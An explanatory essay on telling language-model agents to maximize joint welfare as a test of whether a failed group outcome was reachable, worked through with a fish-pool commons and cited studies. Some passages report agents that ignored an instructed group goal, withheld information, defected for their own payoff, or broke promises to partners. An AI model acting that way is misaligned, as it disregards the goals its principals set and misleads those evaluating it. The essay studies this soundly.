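# Telling agents to cooperate: a test of whether a failed group outcome was reachable

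## Why a failed group outcome is hard to interpret

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) to choose actions. The agent receives a goal and a description of its situation, picks an action, sees the result and picks again. In a multi-agent environment, several agents act on the same situation, so each one's results depend partly on what the others do. Researchers mostly study these environments as small games with fixed rules and a numerical score, because they can then repeat a run many times and change one thing at a time.

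Groups of agents often score far below what the rules of the game allow, and it is hard to tell why from the score alone. One test is to rerun the game and tell every agent to do the best it can for the whole group. If the group still falls short, researchers usually conclude that the agents were unable to do better.

The test applies to several kinds of task. In a commons, agents draw on a shared stock that runs down if they draw too much. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the everyday example of a team of agents that shares a daily allowance of credits for an outside software service and uses it up well before the reset. The whole team then stalls, including the agents that used very little. In bargaining, agents must agree on how to divide something or on the terms of a deal. They may reach no agreement, or settle on a deal when another would have suited both sides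 better. In coordination, agents need to fit their actions together, often without a chance to talk first. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), Yuan, Fang and colleagues built a coordination game where some targets count only if exactly one agent picks them, and others only if all the agents pick them at the same moment.

### A pool of a hundred fish

Suppose five agents share a pool of 100 fish. Each month they all decide, at the same time, how many to take. Whatever remains then doubles, up to a limit of 100. The game lasts twelve months at most, and if it runs the full year the pool must be full again at the end, so the agents cannot profit by emptying it in the last month. (Apart from that final condition, the rules are close to those of GovSim, a benchmark that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*.)

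The group can catch at most 600 fish over twelve months. The pool grows most when 50 fish remain after the catch, which adds 50 new ones. If fewer remain, there are fewer to breed, and if more remain, the limit of 100 cuts the growth short. Since the pool starts full and has to end full, the agents can take only what grows, which is at most 50 fish a month. They reach 600 by each taking 10 fish a month. This total is the computed optimum, meaning the highest total the rules allow, calculated without running any agents.

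Now suppose each agent takes 20 fish in the first month. Nothing is left to double, so the game is over. The five agents have 100 fish between them, a sixth of what they could have had.

Joint welfare is the sum of all the agents' payoffs in an episode, which is one complete play of the game. It is 600 in the good year and 100 in the collapse. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no agent can do better without another doing worse. The collapse is far from Pareto efficient, because every agent got 20 fish when it could have had 120. But a Pareto efficient outcome need not be fair. A year in which one agent took 400 fish and the other four took 50 each would also be Pareto efficient.

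An agent can gain by taking more than 10 fish, even though the group loses. Suppose one agent takes 11 while the others keep to 10. It gains one fish, but the pool now has 49 left and grows back only to 98, so the group has to take two fewer fish next month for the pool to recover. If they share that loss evenly, each agent loses 0.4 of a fish. The greedy agent ends up 0.6 of a fish ahead, and the group as a whole ends up one fish behind. A game is a social dilemma when each agent can gain by doing something that leaves everyone worse off if they all do it. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) formally proves that a similar commons game is a social dilemma.

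The collapse can even be a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each agent, from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose the pool is divided evenly whenever the agents ask for more than it holds, and every agent asks for all 100 fish. Each gets 20. If one agent asked for only 10, it would get 10, the other four would share the remaining 90, and there would still be no fish left to breed.

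Selfish agents can still avoid the collapse. If the other four agents take 10 fish each, an agent that takes the remaining 60 in the first month ends the game with 60 fish, when a year of restraint would have brought it 120. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma, a selfish player has no such reason to hold back. In the version used in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the cooperator with 0, so defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does. In the fish pool, what a self-interested agent should do depends on what it expects of the others, which is part of why a collapse there is so hard to interpret.

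### Three explanations for one collapse

Imagine an observer who has only the record of the catch: 20 fish each, then an empty pool.

There may have been no better outcome available. If the fish did not breed, the record would look the same, and 100 would be the most anybody could get. A milder version is that the rules allow a better outcome, but the agents cannot reach it with the information and communication they have. For example, perhaps nobody told them that the fish breed, or how fast.

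The agents may also have been unable to find the better outcome, perhaps because they misjudged the growth of the pool or failed to look beyond the first month. People make this kind of mistake even when they have no rivals. In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, Moxnes (1998) asked 83 people, most of them from the Norwegian fisheries sector, to manage a simulated fish stock. Each had exclusive rights to the fish, so there was no social dilemma. They still built 60% too much fishing capacity on average and kept the stock 15% below its best level.

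A group also has to find the better outcome together, and agents that are each capable can fail to do so. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, trained one copy of an older model, GPT-3.5, on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian rules, which have drivers pull over to the other side. Although every driver had the same aim, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

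The last possibility is that the agents did not want the better outcome. "Want" is shorthand here and implies nothing about an inner life. An agent's motive, in the sense that matters for the test, is the goal that its choices in fact serve, whatever goal somebody gave it. An agent might have worked out the plan of 10 fish a month and taken 20 anyway, because its choices served its own catch this month, or served staying level with its neighbours. There is some evidence that current models do play for themselves when nobody tells them otherwise. All six models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected throughout when they played a social dilemma only once, and across the study the models justified most of their decisions at least partly by their own payoff. (A model's stated reasons need not be what produced its choice, but here the words and the behavior agree.)

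Good experimental design can rule out one of these explanations without ruling out the others. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four agents draw on a shared electricity reserve that renews itself, much as the fish do. All the agents in a run were copies of the same model (self-play), so the damage from overuse fell on the model that caused it. The researchers told each agent to keep up its own supply and did not mention cooperation. When demand was 20% above the reserve's maximum renewal rate, agents at the ordinary, low level of reasoning effort nearly emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs.

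A better outcome was available. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what a single planner acting for all four users would do under the same rules, and the planner kept the reserve healthy. They also calculated what purely self-interested users would do. Those users kept the reserve healthy too, provided the calculation gave enough weight to later rounds, so selfishness alone is a poor explanation for the failure. Limited planning, a partial grasp of how the reserve renews, and a failure to coordinate could each have produced the same pattern, and the researchers acknowledge that their experiment does not distinguish among them.

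Another result suggests that the reason for failure may differ between models. When the researchers had the agents reason at greater length, the average shortfall of the reserve (measured against the level at which it renews fastest) dropped from 46% to 10% for Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. For GPT-5.4-mini and Grok-4.3, it barely changed, and if anything rose slightly. It seems likely that the Gemini agents had been reasoning too little, but the cause of the other two models' shortfall is unknown.

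### Why the cause matters for the remedy

If no better outcome was available, the system's designer has to change the rules by giving the agents more information, letting them talk, or adjusting the reward for each action. Tewolde and colleagues compared several such changes. The most effective were contracts, in which agents agree to pay one another depending on what each does, and mediation, in which agents may delegate their decision to a third party whose plan they know in advance.

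If the agents could not find the better outcome, they need more skill, which can come from a stronger model or from better instructions on how to think. Yuan and colleagues instructed each agent to ask what a shared task requires of the team. With the payoffs unchanged, the total harvest on GovSim rose to 400, compared with 207 when each agent tried to predict the others. The gain may not come from added skill alone, because asking what the team needs may have shifted the agents' goals as well as their reasoning.

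If the agents did not want the better outcome, somebody has to change their goals through training or instructions. These remedies overlap. A contract that pays agents to hold back is a change of rules, but it works even on agents that remain entirely selfish. Still, a remedy aimed at the wrong cause can be wasted. For example, teaching an agent the arithmetic of fish breeding will not save the pool if the agent already knows it and takes 20 anyway.

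A mistaken diagnosis can also do harm. Hammond and colleagues distinguish miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to choose compatible actions, from conflict, where agents with different goals reach an outcome that is not Pareto efficient. They expect miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating and reasoning about others. Conflict may get worse, because a more capable agent can also pursue its own interest more effectively. A developer who mistakes unwillingness for inability and waits for the next model to fix the problem could end up with agents that deplete the shared pool more efficiently.

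When an agent breaks a promise to its partner, it may have lost track of the promise or may have been pursuing something else, and the broken promise looks the same in both cases. It is very tempting to assume inability when agents are supposed to be on the same side. *CooperBench* (2026), a study of coding agents that work together, attributes their failures to three "capability gaps": the agents do not pass on key information, keep their promises, or anticipate what their partners are doing. Inability probably does explain some of these failures, but a broken promise alone is not enough to show it.

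### The test

The test tries to separate inability from unwillingness by changing only the agents' goals. In the ordinary condition, which is the run whose failure needs explaining, the agents have whatever goals they normally receive. For the instructed condition, researchers rerun the same environment with the same models, rules, information and means of communication, but explicitly tell every agent to maximize joint welfare. They treat the joint welfare the agents then reach, called the instructed ceiling, as the most that these agents can achieve together.

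Suppose the ordinary condition in the fish pool ends in collapse, with 100 fish. If the instructed agents each take 10 fish every month and finish with 600, the better outcome was reachable, meaning these agents could attain it under the rules, information and communication they had. This rules out both availability and skill as explanations, so the collapse in the ordinary condition looks like a matter of goals. If the instructed agents also collapse the pool to 100, the usual reading is that they lack the competence to do better, since we already know from the arithmetic that the rules allow 600. With an instructed ceiling of 350, the usual reading is that 250 of the missing 500 fish were lost because of the agents' ordinary goals and the other 250 because of the limits of their competence.

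The most important assumption here is that agents pursue the group's welfare when told to. There is evidence that they sometimes don't. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told every agent in a group to maximize the group's total revenue, in a game where agents lost nothing by passing on information. Several capable models from 2025 withheld it anyway. A researcher who saw only their instructions and their low score would have attributed the score to a lack of competence.

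## What a success and a failure each prove

The test gives a researcher three numbers to compare. W* is the computed optimum, C is the joint welfare that the agents reach in the instructed condition, and S is their joint welfare in the ordinary condition. The ordinary agents fell short by W* − S, and C divides that shortfall into two parts:

W* − S = (W* − C) + (C − S)

The equation holds for any numbers because C cancels out, so any conclusion drawn from it depends on how people interpret the two parts. The usual interpretation attributes W* − C to a lack of competence and C − S to motive.

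### Two results from the fish pool

In the fish pool, the optimum, W*, is 600 fish. Suppose the ordinary agents take 10 fish each in the first month, the optimal amount, and then empty the pool in the second. They finish with 150 fish, 450 short of the optimum. When the researcher tells the same agents to maximize joint welfare, each takes 7 fish a month for the whole year. The pool never runs down, but the agents leave more fish than it needs to recover, so they finish with 420.

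Telling the agents to cooperate recovered 270 of the 450 lost fish, but not the other 180. The usual interpretation is that 60% of the loss came from the agents' ordinary goals and 40% from their limited skill.

Now suppose the instruction does almost nothing. The agents take 6 fish each in the first month and 7 in the second, then empty the pool in the third. They finish with 165 fish, only 15 more than before. The equation still applies, and it now attributes 435 of the 450 lost fish to a lack of competence.

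However, two different groups could have produced this result. In one, the agents wanted the largest total but thought an empty pool would refill. In the other, the agents understood how the pool worked but ignored the instruction, and each grabbed what it could before the others did. Both groups leave the same record of catches, so they have the same W*, C and S.

### Why a success is stronger evidence

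If the instructed agents catch 420 fish, then 420 was reachable for them. The researcher doesn't need to know why they held back. Perhaps they ignored the instruction and each held back for selfish reasons, but the same agents still got 420 fish under the same rules. (A single good run could be luck, so researchers need to repeat it.)

A successful run shows that the agents could reach the outcome. A failed run is weaker evidence because it shows only one thing they did, while the claim that they could not have done better covers everything they might have done. They may not have tried, like a student who can solve an equation but hands in a blank page.

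Let B be the most that these agents could reach under the rules, information and communication they have. B can't be lower than C or S, because the agents have reached both, and it can't be higher than W*. The agents could not have avoided a loss of W* − B, which is at most W* − C.

In the first example, inability accounts for at most 180 of the lost fish, and at least 270 were reachable. In the second, inability accounts for at most 435, and at least 15 were reachable. That range allows almost every possible explanation, so the second result is nearly useless for diagnosing the failure.

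B and C can differ, though the term "instructed ceiling" treats them as equal. The instruction could even reduce the catch. If it made the agents so cautious that they took 2 fish each a month, they would catch 120 over the year, and the "ceiling" would be lower than the 150 they caught without the instruction.

There is also experimental evidence that agents told to cooperate can score well below what they are capable of. Yadav and colleagues reran their information-sharing game with several changes but kept the group goal. When they added a short protocol (ask for what you need, send what others ask for, submit finished work at once), GPT-5-mini's output doubled. When they paid agents a small bonus for each piece of information they shared, the output of OpenAI's o3 nearly tripled. Sharing had been possible and free from the start, so o3 was evidently more capable than its first score suggested.

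One could object that the protocol gave the agents a plan and the bonus changed their payoffs, so neither result comes from quite the same game. A third change is harder to dismiss. The researchers hid the other agents' revenues, the public system messages and the agents' notes of their own earlier thoughts, and GPT-4.1-mini went from about 12 completed tasks to about 25. In principle, an agent can do anything with more information that it can do with less, since it can ignore the extra. The original 12 tasks were therefore probably not the most these agents could manage. (It's possible that the model cannot ignore text in front of it, in which case being distracted is itself a limit on its competence.)

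### What a failure has to assume

A researcher can conclude from a failed instructed run that the agents lacked competence only if four assumptions hold. The agents must have adopted the goal they were given. The rules, information and communication must be the same in both conditions. Changing the prompt must not have changed the agents' skills. And agents who each see only part of the situation must be able to reach the optimum.

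Uptake is the assumption that most obviously separates language models from the agents in older theories of teamwork. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) defines a team as agents that share a goal and have no private goals. Its mathematical model ensures this by giving every agent the same reward. With language models, a sentence in a prompt has to make every agent want only what is best for the team.

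A single agent that ignores the group's goal can ruin the result. Suppose four of the five fishers adopt the goal and take 10 fish each in the first month, while the fifth ignores it and takes the remaining 60. The game ends with a total catch of 100 fish, the same as if all five had been greedy or none had understood the pool. Although four of the fishers played perfectly, a researcher who looked only at the total could conclude that the whole group was incompetent.

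The second assumption can fail because it is hard to write a new goal without also adding new information. An instruction such as "maximize the group's total by leaving half the fish in the pool" also tells the agents how to reach the goal. If they then caught 600 fish, the researcher would know only that 600 is reachable for agents who have been told how to reach it. Drawing a conclusion from a success therefore also requires assuming that the agents had the same information in both conditions.

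It is less obvious what to tell the agents about one another. An agent told to maximize joint welfare, but not told that the others have the same instruction, might expect them to empty the pool and decide that restraint is pointless. The low score would then reflect what the agents believed about each other. Pynadath and Tambe avoid this problem by assuming common knowledge, meaning that every agent believes the same description of the situation, believes that the others believe it, and so on. An experimenter can get closer to common knowledge by announcing that everyone has the group goal, but the announcement also gives the agents new information. It probably makes sense to tell the agents in both conditions what goal the others have, so that changing the goal doesn't also change how much information they get.

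The third assumption is that an agent's skill stays the same across prompts. It may not, because a prompt can affect how long the agent reasons and what it pays attention to. In the energy experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, one of the three models did much less damage when it reasoned more, although the agents' stated goal stayed the same. If an instruction to serve the group also made agents reason longer, part of the improvement would come from better planning, and the equation would wrongly count it as motive.

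The instruction could also make agents worse at the task. The fishers who took 7 fish a month may have been unable to work out that 10 was safe. Or they may have read "maximize joint welfare" as a request for restraint and skipped the arithmetic, in which case the instruction caused the loss of 180 fish. A simple check is to ask the agents the same factual question in both conditions, such as how many fish there will be next month if 30 remain after the catch. If they answer 60 in one condition and something else in the other, the prompt has changed more than their goals.

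Different goals also call for different skills. An agent maximizing its own catch has to predict what the others will do, while one maximizing the group's catch has to find a good plan for everyone and play its part in it. An agent might be good at one and bad at the other, so a failure in the instructed condition shows at most that it is bad at serving the group.

### What a planner can do that separate agents cannot

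The fourth assumption holds in the fish pool because each agent only needs to know to take 10 fish a month. In many other environments, one agent's best action depends on something only another agent can see. Even perfectly competent agents that all want the same thing may then be unable to reach the computed optimum.

Suppose two fishing crews share a quota of 50 fish a day. If together they bring in more than 50, the harbor master confiscates the entire catch. Each boat breaks down on half of all mornings, independently of the other. Each crew knows whether its own boat works but can't see the other boat or send a message. A crew whose boat works can catch as many fish as it likes.

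A planner who could see both boats would tell each crew to catch 25 fish if both boats worked, and tell the crew of a single working boat to catch 50. But the crews have to choose a number without knowing whether the other boat is out.

| Boats that work | Catch with a planner who sees both boats | Catch if each working boat takes 25 | Catch if each working boat takes 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | 50 | 0 |
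| Only the first | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Only the second | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 37.5 | 25 | 25 |

No pair of choices gives the crews an average catch above 25. If their two numbers add up to 50 or less, the average catch is half the sum. If they add up to more, the crews lose everything when both boats work, and the average is a quarter of the sum. Neither crew can usefully take more than 50, so the sum is at most 100.

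Now suppose a researcher runs this game with two agents, tells them to maximize joint welfare, and gets an average of 25. With W* set at 37.5, the equation reports a competence shortfall of 12.5 fish a day. But the agents have played perfectly. Let D be the best average that agents can achieve when each acts on its own information. The shortfall then has three parts:

W* − S = (W* − D) + (D − C) + (C − S)

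The first part is the loss caused by keeping the agents' information separate. Only the second part, D − C, can be due to competence, and it is zero in this game.

Economists and control theorists have studied D for decades as team decision theory. Ho and Chu define a team as an organization whose members share a single payoff, with each member receiving certain information and controlling its own decision. Shared goals remove incentive problems, but Pratt and Zeckhauser point out that the team's best result still depends on what information its members can pass to one another and at what cost.

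For tasks that unfold over many steps, computer scientists use a model called a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. As *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) describes it, the environment is in one of a finite number of states. At each step, every agent takes an action, and the state and the actions together determine the expected reward and the probabilities of the next state. Each agent then receives its own observation, which may reveal only part of the state. An agent's policy is a rule that picks its next action based on the observations it has received so far. D is the highest expected total reward that any combination of policies can achieve.

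D can never be higher than the optimum of a central planner who sees everything, because the planner could ignore the extra information and copy what the separate agents do. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) proves a more detailed version of this. The attainable value stays the same or falls at each step from a planner who sees the true state, to a planner who sees only what all the agents observe between them, to agents who learn each other's observations one step late, to agents who never learn them.

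They also work through a small example with two agents and two steps. After the first step, each agent receives one of two signals, and the four combinations are equally likely. A planner who sees both signals can choose the best pair of actions for each combination, which yields 2.0, 4.0, 4.4 and 2.0, or 3.1 on average. When each agent sees only its own signal, the best joint strategy yields 2.0, 3.6, 4.4 and 1.0, or 2.75 on average. The agents' best average is therefore about 11% below the planner's, however skilled and well-meaning they are.

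Comparing C with D directly would be best, but D can be extremely hard to calculate. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the problem is NEXP-complete, even for two agents and a limited number of steps. No method can therefore solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. By contrast, a planner who sees the full state can find the optimum in polynomial time. These are worst-case results, and small games like the one with the two boats are easy to solve. In a complicated environment, though, the central planner's optimum may be the only one a researcher can compute.

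In some environments, it's possible to bound the gap instead. *Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP* (2024) does this for one class of problems by constructing three policies that agents can follow with partial information and proving tight bounds on their performance. A less mathematical approach is to write a simple policy by hand and give each agent a copy that acts only on what that agent can see. Separate agents can reach the resulting score, because the scripted agents did, so D must lie between that score and W*.

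Yadav and colleagues used a reference policy in which each scripted agent follows the same ask, send and submit protocol, using only what it can see on its own turn. None of the eight language models they tested got more than 79% of the script's output. A central planner's extra information can't explain that gap, because the scripted agents didn't have it.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' planner also avoids most of this problem. It chooses fixed fractions for how much each user should contribute, cut back and request, and these are the same for all four users, so a user could follow the rule without knowing the others' private situations. The result therefore shows that users with separate information could have preserved the reserve if they had known the rule, but not that these language models could have found the rule themselves. The researchers considered only fixed fractions and don't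 claim that their planner's result is the best possible, so the models may have fallen further short of the optimum than the comparison suggests.

Communication can close the gap between D and W*. If each crew could radio the other to report whether its boat works, the two crews could follow the planner's scheme and average 37.5 fish. An average of 25, the best possible result without the radio, would then be a real failure. Agents also have to communicate well. In *CooperBench*, coding agents could tell each other their plans, but this alone did not improve their coordination.

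Even D can be too high a standard for agents that cannot talk beforehand. Oliehoek and colleagues assume that somebody computes the whole plan in advance and gives each agent its part. Language-model agents often start with no plan, and several plans may be equally good. The two crews can average 25 fish by taking 25 each, or by leaving the first boat in the harbor and letting the second take 50. If the first crew follows the first plan and takes 25 while the second follows the other and takes 50, they go over the quota whenever both boats work, and their average falls to 18.75. This happens even though both crews want the same thing and each is doing its part of an optimal plan. Copies of a single model face a special form of this problem, because they may have no way to decide which of them should play which part.

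## How the goal is set, and whether the agents adopt it

A researcher who wants players to serve their group can tell them to, pay them to or, if the players are machine-learning systems, train them to. None of these methods guarantees that the players adopt the goal, and each can also change things other than the goal. Psychologists and economists ran into both problems with human players decades before anyone tried the test on language models.

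### Telling people what to care about

In *Trust*, Ordóñez-Pinilla and Barbosa describe an experiment that the psychologist Morton Deutsch published in 1958. Deutsch had people play the prisoner's dilemma with one of three instructions. He asked some players to treat the other person's welfare as equally important to their own, told others to care only about themselves, and told the rest to do well for themselves and also beat the other player. In the cooperative group, 89% of the players trusted each other, which in this game means they cooperated, compared with 12.5% in the competitive group.

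Deutsch's cooperative instruction is very close to the one in the test, since a player who weighs both people's welfare equally is trying to maximize their total. In the usual versions of the prisoner's dilemma, such a player should always cooperate. With the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues used, for instance, cooperating raises the pair's total from 3 to 4 if the other player cooperates, and from 2 to 3 if the other defects. So the 11% who didn't cooperate probably either hadn't adopted the goal or hadn't understood the game. We can't tell which, because Deutsch gave his instructions verbally and, as Ordóñez-Pinilla and Barbosa point out, reported no check of whether players had adopted them.

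Still, the gap between the two groups is so large that the instructions must have changed what most people were trying to do. Some may have cooperated only to please the experimenter. That would matter in a study of human kindness, but this test only requires players to make choices that serve the group, whatever their motives.

The competitive instruction also differs from an instruction to be selfish. In the fish pool, a selfish agent does better by holding back if the others do. But an agent that takes the remaining 60 fish in the first month finishes 50 fish ahead of everyone else, so an agent trying to win might empty the pool.

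### Taking the social motive away

Economists have asked the opposite question using public goods games, in which each player can keep some money or put it into a fund that benefits everyone. People usually contribute more than a selfish player would, either because they are kind or because they haven't realized that keeping the money pays them more.

Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, tried to separate kindness from confusion by removing the reasons to be kind, so that any remaining cooperation could be attributed to confusion. The test does the reverse by giving agents a reason to cooperate and attributing any remaining failure to inability.

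Andreoni recruited 120 students, who played ten rounds in groups of five, with new groups each round. Each player received 60 tokens per round. A token was worth one cent to a player who kept it. If the player contributed it instead, each of the five group members got half a cent. Contributing a token thus cost the player half a cent and left the group 1.5 cents better off.

He paid 40 of the students whatever they earned in the game. He paid another 40 according to their rank within the group, from 95 cents a round for the highest earner to 65 cents for the lowest. Keeping every token was still the best strategy, but contributing could no longer benefit the group, because the prize money was fixed. The first 40 students contributed 44% of their tokens on average, and those paid by rank contributed 13%.

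Kindness may not explain the whole difference, because the students who played for rank also saw their rank after each round, and this could have changed their behavior by itself. Andreoni therefore showed the last 40 students their rank but paid them their ordinary earnings, and they contributed 23%. About two thirds of the drop had come from showing students their rank, and the rest from the change in payment.

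Researchers who test language models could also use this control. If the agents told to maximize the group's catch also see a running total of it, a control group could see the same kind of total but keep its ordinary goals. If the control group also started catching more fish over the year, the new goal would explain less of the instructed group's increase.

To estimate how much cooperation came from confusion, Andreoni counted the players who contributed anything. He classed those who contributed when playing for rank as confused. More players contributed when they could see their rank but received ordinary earnings, and he classed these additional contributors as kind. On average over the ten rounds, kindness explained at least 43% of cooperation and confusion at least 33%. The rest could have been either, and he summarized the split as roughly half and half.

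Confusion accounted for 81% of cooperation in the first round and 14% in the last, a change the average doesn't show. Agents that learn during a game could follow a similar pattern. If they do, a short instructed run would measure their early play rather than how well they can play.

One student who played for rank used the best strategy for the first half of the experiment, then gave away every token to "give others a chance." The student plainly understood the game, but the payment scheme had failed to remove his or her kindness, so the method counted this kindness as confusion. The test can make the reverse mistake by counting an agent that is unwilling to cooperate as incompetent.

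Seven years later, Houser and Kurzban, in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, removed the social motive in a simpler way. They had 20 students play in groups of four people, while another 32 each played with three computers. The students knew which of their partners were computers and that the computers' contributions were fixed in advance, and they saw the total of those contributions before deciding how much to contribute. Contributing to a group of computers helps no other player, so the researchers treated such contributions as confusion.

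Students contributed 53% of their tokens when they played with people and 29% when they played with computers. If they were equally confused in both cases, confusion accounts for 54% of the cooperation in the ordinary game.

That assumption is doubtful, but the errors in the two experiments probably go in opposite directions. Paying by rank complicates the game, which could add confusion that the ordinary game doesn't have. Playing with computers whose contributions are already on the screen makes the game easier to understand, which could remove some confusion. I'd trust either estimate much less if the other had been 10% or 90%.

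A selfish player in these games should contribute nothing, so a confused one can only err by giving too much, which looks like kindness. In the fish pool, a confused agent can take too few fish or too many. One that underestimates how fast the fish breed takes 7 a month and looks public-spirited, while one that overestimates it takes 20 and looks greedy, even though both may have the same motive.

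### Training agents on a shared reward

Reinforcement learning seems to avoid the problem of getting agents to adopt the goal. An agent starts out acting roughly at random, and training gradually makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. A researcher who wants a cooperative team can give every agent the whole team's reward, so that training never favors a private interest.

In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared this common reward with individual rewards in nine simple games on a grid. They also tried mixtures, in which an agent's own reward counts for more than another agent's. The table gives the average scores in four of the games.

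| Game | Individual reward | Another agent's reward counts half | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest: Open (apples regrow only if agents leave some nearby) | 67 | 283 | 420 |
| Gift Refinement (tokens gain value when agents give them away) | 105 | 299 | 505 |
| Coop Mining (gold takes several agents to mine, iron takes one) | 446 | 741 | 726 |
| Clean Up (apples grow only if agents clean a river) | 0 | 1,780 | 970 |

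The common reward beat individual rewards in all nine games. In Clean Up, however, agents scored far higher when their reward gave extra weight to the apples they collected themselves than they did under the common reward, even though the common reward matched the team's score exactly.

Guo and colleagues suggest that the common reward made learning harder. When an agent cleans the river, its effect on the team's reward is mixed with the effects of everything the other agents do, so it is hard to determine which actions helped, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. An agent that does nothing also receives the same reward as the agents that work, so training can reinforce idleness. Such an agent behaves like a selfish free rider, although it had nothing to gain from free riding.

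A result of 970 in Clean Up is far below the most that this training method could achieve. The common reward sets the goal that training rewards, but the trained agents may still serve that goal poorly.

The goal also needs to be chosen carefully, because altruism is different from maximizing joint welfare. In another set of runs, Guo and colleagues rewarded agents for shifting the balance of rewards toward others. Under the most altruistic setting, agents in the open harvest game averaged about 255, compared with 420 under the common reward. They sometimes left apples for others to pick, and in extreme cases picked none. Five perfectly selfless agents in the fish pool could likewise leave the fish for one another and catch nothing all year.

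### How much weight the group needs

A motive can lie somewhere between selfishness and complete devotion to the group. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, write an agent's goal as

V = u + λW

where u is the agent's own payoff, W is joint welfare, and λ (lambda) is the extra weight that the agent gives to the group. A selfish agent has a λ of zero. The larger λ becomes, the closer the agent comes to caring only about joint welfare. With a λ of 1, an agent's own fish count twice (once in u and once in W) and everyone else's count once, which matches the middle column of the table above.

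The formula gives the λ an instruction has to produce for an agent to cooperate. In the fish pool, an agent that takes 11 fish instead of 10 gains 0.6 of a fish and leaves the group one fish worse off, so it will hold back if λ is above 0.6. In Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a player that defects gains one point and leaves the pair one point worse off, so it will cooperate only if λ is above 1. An instruction that produces a λ of 0.8 would therefore be enough to stop an agent from taking the eleventh fish, but not enough to stop it from defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

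Huang and colleagues also compared selfish and prosocial language-model agents in GovSim, the commons benchmark. The prosocial agents collected more, survived more often and overused the resource less with every model and contract type tested. This is good evidence that the agents' goals changed in the intended direction. It doesn't show that the agents cared only about joint welfare, because a moderate λ could have produced the same improvement.

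Their main argument is that payment has limits. Suppose two firms have their AI agents build software together. A contract can punish an agent that contributes nothing, but if nobody can observe effort, it can't reward an agent for trying hard. The researchers prove that, under fairly general conditions, some welfare is lost when a contract can't distinguish situations that call for different actions, and that sufficiently prosocial agents can recover it. In a simulated game, the researcher can usually see every action and set each agent's reward to the group's total, which is often impossible outside the laboratory.

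### Telling a language model what to care about

With language models, even payment is a kind of instruction. The agent reads numbers in a prompt rather than receiving money or fish, and those numbers influence its choices only to the extent that it treats them as a goal.

Early attempts to set a model's motive mostly used role descriptions. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2024), Phelps and Russell gave such roles to three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, now a very old model. An altruistic agent might be a "selfless philanthropist" and a competitive one a "ruthless equities trader." Other agents had cooperative or selfish roles, and a control group had no particular motive. Phelps and Russell wrote three prompts for each type and randomly varied superficial details such as capital letters, the names of the options and their order.

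The roles worked best in the dictator game, where one player decides how to divide the money and the other has to accept. On a scale from 0 to 1, average cooperation was 0.44 for the altruistic agents and 0.38 for the cooperative ones, compared with 0.05 for the selfish and 0.03 for the competitive ones. The control group scored 0.18. In a six-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners, the order was the same but the range was narrower, from 0.67 for altruistic agents to 0.34 for competitive ones.

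In the dictator game, the prompt told every agent, including the philanthropist, that the object was to earn money for itself. The altruistic agents' score may therefore reflect a compromise between two instructions rather than how well the model could follow one.

The cooperative agents were also less cooperative toward partners who defected. With the payoffs in this study, cooperating with a defector raises the pair's total from 6 to 7 dollars, so an agent maximizing that total would have cooperated every time. But nobody had told these agents to do that, and Phelps and Russell expected cooperative agents to repay defection with defection, as many cooperative people do. Words like "cooperative" are too ambiguous for the test, so it is safer to name the quantity that the agents should maximize.

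Telling agents which quantity to care about doesn't guarantee that they will act on it either. Phelps and Russell describe an experiment by Horton, who told models that they cared only about the total payoff of both players, only about fairness, or only about themselves. The newer versions of GPT-3 generally chose as instructed, but the instruction made no difference to what the older versions chose.

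More recent models can respond very differently to the same goal. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (Li, Jia and Zhao, 2025) simulates a town with 225 residents and nine neighborhoods, each with room for 50. Residents are happiest when their neighborhood is exactly half full, so the best outcome puts 25 people in each. The researchers told the agents to consider both their own satisfaction and the town's total, but did not say how to weigh them.

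Gemini-2.5-pro reached the best outcome. In 54% of its actions, it raised the town's total without gaining anything itself, and it never gained by lowering that total. OpenAI's o3-mini finished about 14% below the best total. The researchers classed 54.5% of its actions as egoistic and none as altruistic. The split between egoistic and altruistic models persisted across three versions of the prompt, and Li and colleagues conclude that it reflects stable differences between the models.

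That conclusion seems plausible, but the three prompts differed in how much they told agents about the other residents' thinking, and none told agents to care only about the total. o3-mini might have followed such an instruction.

Some of o3-mini's egoistic moves may also have been mistakes. Suppose a resident moves from a neighborhood of 20 people to one of 29, and its satisfaction rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The 19 people it leaves behind each lose 0.04, and the 29 people it joins each lose 0.02, so the town's total falls by 1.24. An agent that works out only the effect on itself will make this move even if it cares about everyone. But Li and colleagues found that o3-mini's written reasoning focused on personal gain, which makes selfishness the more likely explanation.

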